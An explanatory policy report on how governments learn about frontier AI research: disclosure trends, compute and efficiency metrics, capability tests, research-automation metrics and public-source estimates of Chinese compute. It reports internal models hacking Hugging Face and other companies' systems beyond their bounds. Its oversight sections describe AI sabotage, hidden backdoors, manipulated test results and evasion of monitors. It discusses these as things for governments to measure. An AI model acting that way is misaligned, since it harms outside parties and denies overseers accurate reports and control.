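# How governments gather information on AI research, and what reporting requirements can add

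## What governments need to know about AI research and why they often do not know it

Governments gather information on artificial intelligence (AI) research to make policy on it, just as they gather figures on prices, trade and disease. They have four main ways to do this: reading what researchers and companies publish, asking companies for voluntary access, requiring companies by law to report, and using intelligence services to learn about work abroad. None of these gives a full view, because a few companies now do much of the most consequential research and publish only part of it.

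A frontier developer is a company, such as OpenAI, Anthropic or Google, that trains AI models at or near the highest capability of the time. Training compute is the number of arithmetic operations used to train a model, measured in floating-point operations (FLOP). A common rule of thumb is six operations per parameter (an adjustable number inside the model) for each token (a word or piece of a word) of training text. GPT-3, OpenAI's 2020 language model, had 175 billion parameters and trained on 300 billion tokens, so the rule gives 6 × (1.75 × 10^11) × (3 × 10^11), or about 3.15 × 10^23 FLOP. *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (2022) gives 3.14 × 10^23. A legal threshold of 10^26 FLOP, a number that recurs in AI policy, is about 320 times larger. Internal deployment is a developer's use of a model inside the company, often before or without public release. A reporting requirement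 is a legal duty to give a public authority specified information, on a schedule or after a specified event.

### A decision about encryption

Governments have to decide how fast to replace the encryption on their own networks. In June 2026, a US presidential order directed federal agencies to move high-value systems, for certain uses, to post-quantum cryptography by 2030 or 2031, according to the White House's *President Donald J. Trump Secures the Nation Against Advanced Cryptographic Attacks* (2026). Post-quantum cryptography is encryption that uses mathematics chosen to withstand quantum computers. The White House justified the order by citing progress in quantum technology.

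Six months later, a different reason for haste appeared when OpenAI and Anthropic announced on 5 December that their researchers had independently found weaknesses in some of the cryptographic systems that secure internet communications (Anews, *OpenAI, Anthropic identify vulnerabilities in internet encryption systems*, 2026). The companies had told the US government first. Business Today's *OpenAI, Anthropic uncover encryption weaknesses in cryptography using unreleased AI* adds that the government had already referred to the findings on 2 December, when it called for a faster changeover, and that both companies moved their own migration from several years away to the first half of 2027.

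An official who must now judge whether 2030 is soon enough, and how much cyber-defence money to spend on finishing earlier, would want to know:

- what the strongest unreleased models can do against the encryption in use, and at what cost;
- how long it will be before a model that anyone can buy or download does the same;
- whether developers in other countries have found the same weaknesses;
- whether the replacement encryption is safe from the new methods;
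- how long each agency needs to change over, and which systems hold the secrets that matter most.

Federal agencies can work out their own changeover times, but nearly everything else on the list is held inside companies or abroad. The companies have publicly answered one question, saying that the findings do not affect the new US post-quantum standards. Business Today notes that they have not made their testing methods or the dates of discovery public. Outsiders cannot tell how much more officials have heard in private. The government had something to act on because two companies chose to test unreleased models for this ability and then passed on what they found.

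### Forecasting, policy and early warning

An official can put such facts to three uses, and each makes its own demands on the way the government collects them.

Forecasting means estimating what AI systems will be able to do, and by when. Forecasters need the same quantity measured in the same way over several years, but they can work with delayed data, because a figure that arrives six months late still improves the trend line. Axios' *OpenAI, Anthropic issue dire cyber threat warning* (2026) reported that in August 2026 more than 100 companies, including OpenAI and Anthropic, warned in an open letter that organisations had only months to prepare for AI-enabled cyberattacks. An official who is asked for money on the strength of this forecast has to judge whether "months" is right without most of the evidence the signatories hold.

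Governments need detailed information about a particular problem when they make policy, and later they need evidence of whether it worked so they can adjust it. For example, a ministry that tightens export controls on AI chips needs to know how much foreign developers depend on those chips. A year later, it needs to know whether those developers' training runs have shrunk or whether they have found other suppliers.

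Early warning is notice of a specific development in time to act on it, so speed matters more than precision. *The Closing Window* (2026), a paper on how governments could lose their ability to restrain advanced AI, argues that officials need this notice before developers build either catastrophically dangerous systems or systems that can automate AI research. An annual disclosure would serve a forecaster well but be nearly useless for early warning. A rule that companies must report an accident within three days would be useful for early warning but much less so for forecasting.

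### Why the information is missing

Frontier developers once published most of what a forecaster would need. *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners* (2020), the paper that introduced OpenAI's GPT-3, gave the model's size, number of layers, batch size and learning rate, and listed the five datasets in its training mix with the weight of each. It also reported that a bug in the filter had left some test questions in the training data, which affects how far the model's scores can be trusted.

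OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra in September 2026. The section on data and training in OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) runs to a few paragraphs and gives no parameter count, compute figure or token count. OpenAI's *Public Summary of Training Content for GPT-6 Astra* (2026), which the European Union's AI Act requires, gives somewhat more information. At the launch, OpenAI said it had trained the model on more than 100,000 graphics processors (GPUs) at its site in Texas, according to Constellation Research's *OpenAI launches GPT-6 Astra*.

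| | GPT-3 (2020) | GPT-6 Astra (2026) |
|---|---|---|
| Parameters | 175 billion | Not given |
| Design and settings | 96 layers; batches of 3.2 million tokens; learning rate 0.6 × 10^-4 | Not given |
| Training text | 300 billion tokens from five named datasets, with weights | "More than 10 trillion tokens"; one dataset named, Common Crawl |
| Training compute | About 3.14 × 10^23 FLOP | Not given |
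| Hardware | V100 processors on a Microsoft cluster | More than 100,000 GPUs in Texas |

The European form offers three size ranges for text, and the top one starts at 10 trillion tokens, so models trained on 11 trillion and 100 trillion tokens would fall in the same range. The legal duty to complete the form still produced facts missing from the system card's training section. OpenAI disclosed in the form that three of its earlier models, GPT-5.4, GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.6, had generated some of the training data, and that it had collected some data as late as 6 August, four weeks before release. Anthropic is no more open about its own models. *Behold Mythos!*, an account of Claude Mythos 5 and Claude Fable 5, lists parameter count, architecture, training data and methods as undisclosed.

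*The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025), a broader measure, also suggests that companies have become less open. It scored 13 companies on 100 indicators of openness. The average score rose from 37 in 2023 to 58 in 2024, then fell to 40 in 2025. Training data and training compute were among the most opaque subjects, and no company adequately disclosed how far its training data overlapped with the tests it reported. Changes in method explain part of the rise and fall. The 2024 rise owed much to a new procedure in which companies filed reports for the index, and for 2025 the researchers rewrote the indicators and added secretive companies that they had not scored before. Changes at individual companies are harder to attribute to the method. Meta's score fell by 29 points and OpenAI's by 14, and AI21 Labs, which disclosed its training compute in 2024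 (6 × 10^23 FLOP), did not do so in 2025.

Developers may use a model internally for weeks or months before releasing it to the public, and some models are never released. In April 2026 Anthropic decided against general release of Claude Mythos Preview because of its large increase in capabilities, and gave it only to a limited set of partners for defensive security work. An official who tested only the publicly available models that spring would have underestimated what AI could do. Models can also pose risks before release. In July 2026 OpenAI models inadvertently hacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data, and OpenAI later conceded that it could have reacted sooner, as The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) reported. After that incident OpenAI put strict controls on training and testing, and initially limited Astra to restricted internal use. *The Closing Window* warns that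 without visibility into development, officials might not know that a catastrophically dangerous model existed even after its release.

Companies also have legitimate reasons to withhold information. When OpenAI withheld the size, hardware, compute and training method of GPT-4 in 2023, it cited competition and the safety implications of large models. Both reasons have force, since detailed technical information helps rival firms and may help criminals or hostile states. In comments to the Trump administration in March 2025, Google asked it to avoid "overbroad disclosure requirements", while Anthropic urged the federal government to build the capacity to assess powerful AI systems quickly, according to Transformer's *What AI companies want from Trump*. The Institute for Progress, a US think tank, argued in a 2026 report that the commercial objection to disclosure is weak for general facts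 about how AI improves, because most frontier developers in the United States and China probably know them already. It accepted the objection for recent breakthroughs that foreign companies lack. Concerns about competitors do not always justify withholding information from a government that can keep it confidential.

### Two early proposals

The case for a standing government effort predates most of this secrecy. In *Why and How Governments Should Monitor AI Development* (2021), Jess Whittlestone, then at the University of Cambridge, and Jack Clark, then at Anthropic, proposed that governments measure and monitor AI much as they track inflation. They defined measurement as gathering information that reduces uncertainty, such as how well a face-recognition system works on different groups of people. Monitoring means repeating the same measurement to track changes over time. They complained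 that governments instead convened experts when a problem arose, which they considered slow and haphazard.

Under their two-part programme, governments would test systems already in use for bias, fragility and other harms, and would track new capabilities through publication counts, benchmark scores and the compute behind published results. In one of their examples, which closely matches the encryption case, a spike in research on AI for cyberattack might prompt a government to spend more on cyber defence. They suggested starting with small pilot projects, each tied to a clear policy need, because they feared that a measurement office might produce figures no policymaker had asked for.

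The plan relied on the openness of AI research at the time. In a footnote, Whittlestone and Clark specified that governments would examine what any customer could buy and would not seek privileged access to company information, though elsewhere they allowed for confidential sharing about emerging threats. Monitoring papers and products would probably have missed the cryptographic findings of 2026, which came from tests of unreleased models. Whittlestone and Clark also predicted that if governments did nothing, the gap in knowledge between companies and the state would widen, followed by unpleasant surprises and then hurried lawmaking. Judging by what developers publish, the gap did widen.

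By 2023 the focus had shifted to information that only companies held. The Ada Lovelace Institute's *Keeping an eye on AI* (2023), written for a British audience, surveyed the existing trackers and identified gaps in their coverage. Developers did not systematically report how much compute they used for training and deployment, or the size and origin of their training data. Epoch, a research group that catalogues AI models, had to rely on voluntary disclosure and its own estimates, and so missed unreleased models. A public database of AI incidents depended on news stories and user reports, which tend to cover spectacular failures more than common ones. Developers abroad were also doing much of the frontier work, and Britain's legal powers largely did not extend to them.

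The Ada Lovelace Institute recommended starting with voluntary disclosure, in which companies would give advance notice of new capabilities in return for guidance on regulation. If companies withheld information, Parliament could make disclosure mandatory for systems above some level of risk. In the meantime, the government could begin a national record of AI harms, collect data on compute use, and ask developers to report when they began large training runs. The institute favoured tracking compute because it is easier to observe than talent or data, but warned that more efficient methods could make it a less reliable guide to capability.

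Governments have since built parts of both schemes. The United States set up an AI Safety Institute in 2023, now the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), and in August 2024 OpenAI and Anthropic agreed to let it test new models before and after release (SC Media, *OpenAI, Anthropic to give model access to NIST's AI Safety Institute*). California, New York and the European Union have passed disclosure laws. Yet the Institute for Progress found in 2026 that the great majority of the information policymakers would need to follow AI research automation, the use of AI systems to carry out AI research, was not covered by any disclosure requirement. By its reading, neither the California nor the New York law would have required OpenAI to disclose a recent case in which an internally deployed model reached the open internet and hacked other companies' systems.

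### From source to decision

A fact about AI research passes through five stages before it affects policy: source, collection, checking, analysis and decision. It can get lost at any of them. Suppose a developer starts an unusually large training run. The source is whoever or whatever holds that fact, such as an engineer, the company's computing logs or a supplier's invoices. The state may collect it through a published paper, a voluntary briefing, a compulsory report or an intercepted message. Officials then check it against information the company did not write, such as chip deliveries or the power drawn by a data centre. Specialists analyse what a run of that size implies about the model's likely abilities. Finally, a minister or agency decides what to do, and the right decision may be to do nothing.

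Strength at one stage does not make up for weakness at another. An honest report is of little use to an agency if nobody there can interpret it, and even the best analysts cannot do much with a figure that the company has defined to suit itself. Whittlestone and Clark fear a failure at the last step, where an office is cut off from policymakers and its sound analysis reaches nobody with the power to act.

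A licence requires a developer to get an authority's permission before training or releasing a model, whereas a reporting requirement lets the developer go ahead as long as it tells the authority. Reporting still has drawbacks. It takes staff time, creates another place from which trade secrets can leak, and gives officials the facts they would need to restrict research later. *The Closing Window* sees that last effect as the purpose of reporting, and treats mandatory reports on capabilities, incidents and hardware stockpiles as the minimum a government needs to know when to restrain development. The Institute for Progress wants a narrower requirement, in which Congress would mandate disclosure about risk management and incidents but leave the general science of AI to voluntary publication. It also warns against creating a regulatory apparatus that is likely to be misused. Reporting need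 not lead to licensing, though a government that wanted licences would have trouble writing sensible conditions without the reports.

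## What to measure to see where AI research is heading

Nobody can measure AI progress directly, so a government that wants reports from developers has to decide which figures to ask for. Some figures are useful for early warning because they change before a more capable model exists, while others change only afterward.

| Quantity | Leads or lags | Who holds the figures |
|---|---|---|
| Compute and its split between uses | Leads: developers secure chips months before they finish a model | Developers; chip sellers and cloud companies hold part |
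| Algorithmic efficiency | Moves with progress, but researchers can only measure it afterwards | Developers; outsiders can estimate it from published models |
| Capability test results | Current for insiders; late for outsiders, who wait for release | Developers; independent testers for released models |
| Spending | Leads: revenue pays for the next round of chips | Company accounts |
| Research staff | Lags: companies change their hiring after the work has changed | Personnel records; partly visible on LinkedIn |
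| Gap between internal and released models | Leads: shows what the public may get next | Developers |

### Compute and its uses

Computing capacity limits how large the next models can be. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI quadrupled its computing power in 2024 and again in 2025. For the end of 2025, its median estimates were the equivalent of 1.74 million Nvidia H100 chips for OpenAI, 1.58 million for Google DeepMind and 1.19 million for Anthropic. The ranges for OpenAI (1.25 to 2.19 million) and Google DeepMind (1.01 to 2.55 million) overlap so much that either could have been ahead. These figures cover the chips that each developer uses. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users Documentation* (2026) explains that ownership would be a poor guide because some developers rent most of their capacity.

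National chip counts are also a poor guide. Epoch AI estimates that at the end of 2025 OpenAI used only 10% to 15% of the world's working AI compute, and that the five best-resourced developers together probably used less than half. The leading companies can therefore increase their compute faster than chip production grows for a few years, by taking a larger share. After that, chip production will constrain them more tightly.

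How a company divides its compute between uses matters as much as the total. OpenAI divided its 2025 compute about evenly between research and development (R&D) and inference, which means running finished models. A company that moved compute from serving customers to research could speed up its next model without buying more chips. *Measuring AI R&D Automation* (Chan, Padarath and colleagues, 2026) points to another shift worth watching. If AI agents take over research tasks, the developer will spend more of its compute running models for its own staff.

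Total processor allocation can also stay almost flat while the work changes. On 7 August 2026, OpenAI restricted where its staff could run GPT-6 Astra because early evidence suggested that the model might have critical hacking abilities. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) reports that, in the training workloads it analysed, processor allocation to Astra-class models fell by a further 59.2% in the following week. Allocation to other models rose by 17.2%, offsetting about 85% of the drop. An official who saw only the total would have missed almost all of the restrictions' effect.

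### Effective compute and threshold drift

The same amount of compute buys more ability each year, because researchers find better algorithms and better data. Effective compute adjusts for this. It is physical compute multiplied by an efficiency factor:

E = C × A

Here C is the number of FLOP the developer uses. A is the compute that methods from a chosen base year need to reach a given test score, divided by the compute that current methods need to reach it. If the old methods needed 3 × 10^24 FLOP and the new ones need 10^24, A is 3. Chan and colleagues express the same idea as a yearly percentage reduction in the compute needed, so tripling efficiency in a year is a 67% reduction.

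Efficiency gains make any legal threshold set in physical FLOP less effective over time. Suppose lawmakers choose 10^26 FLOP because models trained with that much compute have just acquired an ability that worries them. If efficiency triples every year (an illustrative rate), a developer can build an equally able model with about 3.3 × 10^25 FLOP a year later, and with about 1.1 × 10^25 after two years. Both models fall below the threshold, though they have the ability that prompted the rule. The largest developers stay above the threshold as long as their training runs keep growing, but the rule does not cover companies that reach the same ability later with less compute.

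Lawmakers could lower the number every year to keep pace, but they would need to know the rate, and small errors compound quickly.

| Yearly gain in efficiency | Compute for the same ability after one year | After two years |
|---|---|---|
| 2 times | 5 × 10^25 FLOP | 2.5 × 10^25 FLOP |
| 3 times | 3.3 × 10^25 FLOP | 1.1 × 10^25 FLOP |
| 9 times | 1.1 × 10^25 FLOP | 1.2 × 10^24 FLOP |

Growth in physical compute is easier to measure than growth in efficiency. If OpenAI's physical compute grew fourfold each year and its efficiency tripled, as in the illustrative case, its effective compute would grow twelvefold. The fourfold figure is a measured estimate, but it covers the company's total capacity, not a single training run. OpenAI's September 2026 figures on research did not include a yearly efficiency rate, and the three measurements Anthropic proposed that month do not cover efficiency.

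The best recent evidence is indirect. METR (Model Evaluation and Threat Research), a nonprofit in Berkeley, spent 11 weeks examining Anthropic's internal data and published its findings in November 2026. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* reported that Anthropic's benchmark scores had grown at 1.9 times their earlier rate since October 2025, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. METR was confident that faster growth in training compute did not cause the acceleration, and it attributed most of the acceleration to AI's help with the research. *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, by thezvi, quotes a METR employee, speaking personally, who said that efficiency gains appeared to be a very large part of the speed-up in AI R&D. If efficiency went from tripling every year to tripling every six months, it would grow ninefold in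 a year, and the threshold would drift as far in one year as it previously did in two.

Even a careful measurement of A may not apply to the largest models. Chan and colleagues cite a comparison of transformers, the design behind today's language models, with an older design called the LSTM. Transformers were 6.3 times as efficient at 10^15 FLOP and 26 times as efficient at 3 × 10^16 FLOP. Both experiments were billions of times smaller than a 10^26 FLOP training run. Measuring A at full scale could mean training expensive models that the company would never use. Efficiency also doesn't measure the best attainable result. Developers might find ways to score 50% on a test with less and less compute while the top score stays at 75%.

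### Capability tests

Officials care about what models can do, and test results come closest to measuring that. METR times skilled programmers on a set of software tasks and uses the results to estimate how long a task each model can complete. According to the newsletter Understanding AI, GPT-2 could complete tasks that take a person about two seconds, and GPT-5 could complete tasks that take around three hours. The Institute for Progress estimates that the length of software engineering tasks models can complete doubles roughly every seven months. At that rate, it would rise from three hours to nearly ten within a year.

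Such scores indicate how much research work AI could take over, but a company's real projects are harder to automate than a test because they have vague goals, run for longer and depend on other people's work. Tests also become less informative as models improve. Claude Opus 4.6 saturated all of Anthropic's cyber evaluations, as Chan and colleagues note, so a better model could score little higher on them. They add that developers may leave out weak results.

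An index that combines many tests depends less on any single one. Epoch AI found that the best score on its Epoch Capabilities Index has grown about 90% faster since April 2024 than it did before. Much of the change seems to come from reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering. In a separate analysis, Epoch AI found that reasoning models' scores rose two to three times as fast as those of other models, but it could not determine a precise growth rate because several curves fitted the data well.

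Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, has proposed using perplexity, which should not saturate in the same way. Perplexity measures how well a model predicts the next token of text it has not seen, and lower is better. In *Perplexity and Intelligence*, which OpenAI published in November 2026, he gives the logarithm of perplexity as about 0.99 for GPT-3.5, 0.91 for GPT-4 and below 0.8 for recent models. If these are natural logarithms, GPT-3.5 was on average as uncertain as if it were choosing among 2.7 equally likely tokens, and the recent models as if they were choosing among fewer than 2.3. Pachocki concedes that nobody could have known in advance which abilities would appear at which level.

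Perplexity also captures only pretraining, the first stage of training, in which a model learns from a large body of text. thezvi points out that OpenAI's chart puts GPT-4 and GPT-5.2 at similar levels, although they were released almost three years apart. OpenAI made most of its progress in that period through later stages of training and the move to reasoning models. A government that relied on perplexity alone would have missed the change that stands out in Epoch's index.

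### Spending and staff

Revenue is an early sign of future compute because it pays for chips. Todd (2026), in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?*, reports that combined revenue at frontier companies, excluding Google's Gemini, grew 3.2 times in 2024, 4.7 times in 2025 and at an annualised rate of 8 times in 2026. Todd attributes this acceleration largely to a change in the mix of companies rather than to every company speeding up. OpenAI's revenue has been growing 3 to 4 times a year and Anthropic's 10 times, so the total grows faster as Anthropic becomes a larger part of it.

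How a company divides its research budget may be more informative than the size of the budget. One measure of this is capital share, which is compute spending as a percentage of all AI R&D spending. A company that spends $3 billion on research compute and $1 billion on its researchers has a capital share of 75%. A rising share could mean that machines are replacing labour, though an increase in chip prices would also raise it.

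METR (2026) proposed comparing the cost of human and machine research directly with an "expenditure horizon", the budget at which people become more cost-effective than AI agents at improving a result. Its example was the NanoGPT speedrun, a contest to train a small language model as fast as possible, where each further 1% improvement costs very roughly $2,500 in human labour. A rising horizon would mean that agents remain the cheaper choice for larger projects.

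Headcount is a slow and ambiguous signal. AI tools can make each researcher more valuable while some essential tasks still need people, so a company may keep hiring until shortly before it needs far fewer staff. Surveys of researchers give quicker results but overstate AI's effect. Anthropic employees who used its most capable internal model told METR that they were about 12 times as productive as they would have been without AI, while METR found that the company's progress had roughly doubled. Bottlenecks may explain part of the difference. If AI does half the steps in a project 12 times faster and leaves the other half unchanged, the project goes only 1.8 times faster.

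METR (2026) had already criticised an earlier staff survey at Anthropic, in a review published in May. METR thought the survey provided little evidence about the overall level of risk because of its sample size, coarse questions and framing.

Counts of code are more objective, but they are only loosely linked to research. Anthropic's contributors merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2021–2024. Kwa (2026), a METR researcher, applied several standard economic models to this figure and concluded that coding agents alone had more than doubled the output of an Anthropic researcher. His result assumes that each line of code is as good as it was before 2025, and some of his colleagues disagree with him. According to The Decoder, Anthropic judged that Claude's code was somewhat worse than human code in late 2025 and roughly equal by mid-2026.

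### Unreleased models

The further a developer's best internal model is ahead of its best public one, the further outside measurements lag behind. In August 2026, the Institute for Progress noted that Epoch AI's independent tests showed no recent speed-up in capabilities. Three months later, after seeing scores for unreleased models, METR reported its near-doubling at Anthropic. In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, thezvi writes that someone looking only at public models could still argue that progress had jumped once, with Claude Mythos, and otherwise kept its old pace, but the internal results rule this out.

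Anthropic finished training three such models, which METR calls Models 2, 3 and 4, between July and October 2026. Model 2 scored 62.8% on a test of how well AI can substitute for Anthropic's own researchers, compared with 50.3% for Mythos 5, according to thezvi's *Anthropic Risk Report*. Anthropic disclosed the score in an August report that covered events up to 15 July, so even a company's own disclosures can be a month old when published.

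Routine operating data can sometimes reveal that a company is using a model it has not released. OpenAI's chart of spending per researcher on AI agents shows a steep rise from late July 2026. Willison (2026), a software developer, guessed that this was when staff gained access to GPT-6 Astra, which the company released in September. An official who received these figures every week might have asked about the rise at the time.

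### Fourteen metrics for automated research

Research automation deserves its own metrics because it could change the speed of all other AI research. Chan and colleagues proposed 14 metrics and distinguished three things that people often confuse. The extent of automation is how much of the research AI carries out. The pace of progress is how fast capabilities and safety methods improve as a result. The oversight gap is the difference between how much oversight the research needs and how much it gets. Extensive automation need not widen the gap if AI makes few mistakes and people have more time to check its work. A company with many capable reviewers can still have a wide gap if it decides that reviewing costs too much.

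| Metric | What the developer would record | Bears on |
|---|---|---|
| 1. AI R&D tests | Scores on tasks such as replicating papers | Extent, progress |
| 2. Human–AI comparisons | Results of people, AI and mixed teams on the same tasks | Extent, progress, oversight |
| 3. Oversight red-teaming | Share of staged sabotage attempts that monitors catch | Oversight |
| 4. Misalignment tests | Tendency to deceive, sabotage or cheat on tasks | Oversight |
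| 5. Compute efficiency | Yearly fall in compute needed for a given score | Extent, progress |
| 6. Staff views | Researchers' own estimates of time saved | Extent, progress, oversight |
| 7. High-stakes decisions | AI's part in decisions such as launching a training run | Extent, oversight |
| 8. Researchers' time | Hours spent on coding, reviewing AI output and so on | Extent, oversight |
| 9. Oversight retrospectives | Defects in AI-generated work, by level of review | Oversight |
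| 10. Subversion incidents | Real attempts by AI to undermine research | Oversight |
| 11. Headcount and performance | Number, seniority and output of researchers | Extent, progress, oversight |
| 12. Compute distribution | Compute used for each research activity | Extent |
| 13. Capital share | Compute as a percentage of R&D spending | Extent |
| 14. Permission lists | Actions AI may take with and without human approval | Extent, oversight |

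Chan and colleagues suggest that governments set up confidential reporting for metrics 7, 10, 12 and 13, perhaps publishing only totals for the whole industry. Companies would be reluctant to make some of these figures public. The metric on high-stakes decisions, for example, would reveal a company's strategy. For that metric, staff would fill in a short form each time they made a major decision, noting whether AI had drafted the options or made a recommendation they adopted with little change. Staff might understate AI's role to protect their reputations.

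Subversion incidents include sabotaged experiments, hidden backdoors in code and manipulated test results. The count might rise because models are behaving worse or because the company has built better monitors, and it might be zero because the models are evading detection. Officials would therefore need to know how the company looks for incidents as well as how many it finds. Industry-wide figures could also mislead them, because one company could automate quickly while the average hardly moved.

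The Institute for Progress covers a broader field. It lists five categories of information:

- general AI capabilities and the science behind them, such as how much different kinds of training contribute to progress;
- AI's ability to do research tasks, including engineering, generating ideas and managing projects;
- each company's automation activities, including staffing, compute use, the tasks it delegates and the gap between its internal and public models;
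- how companies manage the risks of automation, and any incidents;
- the documents in which companies set out how their models should behave.

Most of the 14 metrics fit into the second, third and fourth categories. The institute adds two items that matter for forecasting. It wants each company to break down its progress in units of effective compute, so outsiders can see how much came from pretraining, later training, algorithms and data. It also wants test scores for internal and public models side by side, which none of the 14 metrics requires. Chan and colleagues go further on oversight, proposing staged sabotage and systematic checks on finished work. They would have companies report their compute distribution to governments in confidence, whereas the institute would like companies to publish it voluntarily, because it thinks the public interest outweighs the commercial sensitivity.

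### What OpenAI and Anthropic have published

Both companies released figures on research automation in September 2026. OpenAI reported that, by mid-August, its research organisation ran 3.1 eight-hour days of AI agent work for every day of human work. The ratio had been below one before June. The median researcher used more than $600 of inference a day at the prices OpenAI charges customers, and the researcher at the 90th percentile used more than $7,000. The number of experiments per active experimenter reached its highest level since tracking began in January 2025, though the company's compute had also grown a lot.

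OpenAI's other figures suggest that the agents still depend heavily on people. Over the previous six months, humans intervened at least once in more than half of the successful tasks that would take a person four to eight hours. High-level planning remained a minimal fraction of the agents' output. OpenAI nevertheless said it had met its goal of building an automated research intern, a system that carries out well-defined tasks under human direction. It aims to have an automated researcher by March 2028, and thinks the law should require companies to track their progress publicly.

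Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* covers AI's share of the research, oversight of AI agents and the allocation of compute. Claude led 26% of Anthropic's AI R&D work in August, up from less than 1% in February, according to Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?* "Led" means level 4 on Epoch AI's scale from 0 (no AI involvement) to 5 (full autonomy). At that level, AI completes most of a task from a general request while a person supervises. AI worked at level 3 (close collaboration) or higher in more than 90% of the work, and reached level 5 in none of it.

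About 30,000 agents were working at any one time on Anthropic's most-used internal platform. In August, an automated monitor examined more than a billion of their decisions and blocked more than 21,000, or about one in 47,000. The block rate does not measure how many harmful actions the monitor let through. A second system flagged roughly 100,000 transcripts a week for further automated review, and about 50 of those reached a human. In one week of July, safety work received about 6% of the compute Anthropic used for AI R&D, and about 12% of the portion used for AI-driven research.

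The two sets of figures are hard to compare. An agent-workday measures running time, including time that agents waste, while Anthropic's 26% is a judgement about who led the work, based on internal records such as Slack messages. Business Today's *Anthropic says Claude now leads 26% of its AI R&D work* notes that the company acknowledged the lack of standard methods and the risk of using AI to evaluate AI's work. The two companies have at least begun to draw on Epoch AI's work, which includes the classification OpenAI uses to sort its agents' tasks.

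### Thresholds for action

A metric is more useful to a government if someone has decided in advance what to do when it reaches a certain level. In *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research*, Bodkin, Sokhansanj and Hadfield (2026) write that neither company had proposed levels at which its new automation metrics would trigger limits. They also criticise the 14 metrics as lagging proxies with no clear danger point. They propose a pass-or-fail test instead. Independent auditors would ask the people responsible for a piece of research to explain it without AI assistance, and work on it would stop if those people could not.

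The companies have other kinds of thresholds. OpenAI's August restrictions on Astra followed from its Preparedness Framework, which ties security measures to dangerous capabilities. Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, its rules for matching safeguards to risk, includes a threshold for "dramatic acceleration" of research. Benzinga's *Anthropic Raises AI Risk Concerns* (2026) reported that in August 2026 Anthropic did not yet believe its research was moving twice as fast as it would without AI. In November, after reading METR's findings, Ajeya Cotra of METR thought Anthropic had probably crossed the threshold. Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish promised a report on where the company stood against the policy, according to ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026).

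Part of the difficulty is that "twice as fast" can be measured against different baselines. In its August statement, Anthropic compared the speed of its research with that of an imagined version of the company that had no AI help. METR's figure of 1.9 compares the growth of test scores with their growth in the period before October 2025, when Anthropic's researchers already had some AI help. A company could be twice as fast by one measure but not the other, so a threshold has to specify the baseline.

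OpenAI's perplexity proposal may lead to common limits, which Sam Altman, the company's chief executive, said he hoped developers could agree on. They would first have to agree on how to calculate perplexity, because companies split text into tokens differently and test on different data, and both affect the score.

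## What can be learned from public sources

Open-source intelligence is intelligence drawn from public material (the term is unrelated to open-source software). Collecting it requires no legal power, so a think tank or a rival state can do it too. Outsiders can estimate compute better than most other things that drive AI progress, because chips need factories, buildings, electricity and cooling, all of which leave records. They know least about algorithms, which a company can improve without building anything physical.

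### Papers, patents and job advertisements

Counting papers shows where researchers focus their effort. Whittlestone and Clark cite the AI Index, an annual survey from Stanford University, which found that computer vision accounted for 31.7% of AI preprints (papers posted before peer review) in 2020. They argue that if governments had followed scores on standard image-recognition tests, they could have anticipated commercial face recognition and checked the systems for bias before companies deployed them.

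Reading one paper closely can help with a narrower question, such as how good Chinese chips are. A team led by Huawei, China's biggest AI chip developer, reported that it had post-trained 1.6-trillion-parameter models from the Chinese developer DeepSeek on Huawei's Ascend 910C chips. Tom's Hardware's *Huawei-led team claims it post-trained DeepSeek's 1.6-trillion-parameter models on Ascend 910C chips* called this a genuine result for the chips. It added that post-training, which tunes an already pretrained model, is less demanding than pretraining, and that DeepSeek had reportedly failed to complete a training run for an earlier model on Ascend chips. The paper therefore leaves open whether Chinese developers still need Nvidia's chips for their largest training runs.

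Patents describe inventions in more detail than most company announcements, but patent offices usually publish applications 18 months after filing, and a company that prefers secrecy can choose not to file. Job advertisements appear much earlier and can reveal that a company wants chip designers or is staffing a new site, but they show only what it hopes to do.

### Company accounts and chip shipments

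Companies that sell shares to the public have to tell investors things they might otherwise keep private. In the filing for its share offering, SpaceX gave processor counts and power figures for Colossus 2, its data centre in Memphis, Tennessee. SpaceX also disclosed in the filing that Anthropic had agreed to rent capacity there, according to Cleanview, a market-data firm.

Analysts have less public information about data centres in China. *The Chinese AI Infrastructure Boom* (Everlyn, Patel and Schaabi, 2026) notes that the largest tenant of Chinese data centres files no annual report with US regulators and that several of the largest landlords have never listed on a stock exchange. Published estimates of the country's data-centre capacity differ by a factor of 15. Everlyn, Patel and Schaabi count over 24 gigawatts (GW) across more than 1,000 facilities of all kinds, compared with 56 GW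 for the United States. Their firm, SemiAnalysis, sells its data-centre model to companies and does not publish it, as FAS's *Tracking Hyperscale AI Data Center Growth with Satellite Imagery* points out, so outsiders cannot easily check the figures.

Chinese state-owned companies publish what they want to buy. In 2026 China Telecom invited bids for an estimated 5,248 AI servers. *Can China's chips power its AI boom?*, a commentary in the state newspaper Global Times, cited the tender as proof that China's AI infrastructure is "far from opaque" and dismissed talk of smuggled American chips as absurd. The tender is good evidence of what one operator plans to install, but it provides no evidence about smuggling, because buyers do not seek smuggled chips through public tenders.

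ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?* approached the national total from two directions. One analyst added up chip shipments, reports of smuggling, domestic production and rented Western cloud capacity, and arrived at about 2.7 million H100-equivalents. An H100-equivalent (H100e) is the peak performance of one Nvidia H100 chip, so the unit allows comparisons between different chips. A colleague who had not seen that number estimated how much computing China's AI services need:

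- chatbots, recommendation systems, surveillance and other uses would keep 237,000 H100e running continuously;
- if working chips are busy 55% of the time, those uses need about 431,000;
- training adds 128,000, for a total of about 558,000;
- if only 20% of all the chips in the country are in operation at a given moment, the total is about 2.8 million.

The close agreement offers limited reassurance because the colleague considered anything from 10% to 30% plausible for the last step, which would give totals from 5.6 million down to 1.9 million. He also acknowledged that both estimates could be wrong in ways that cancelled out by chance.

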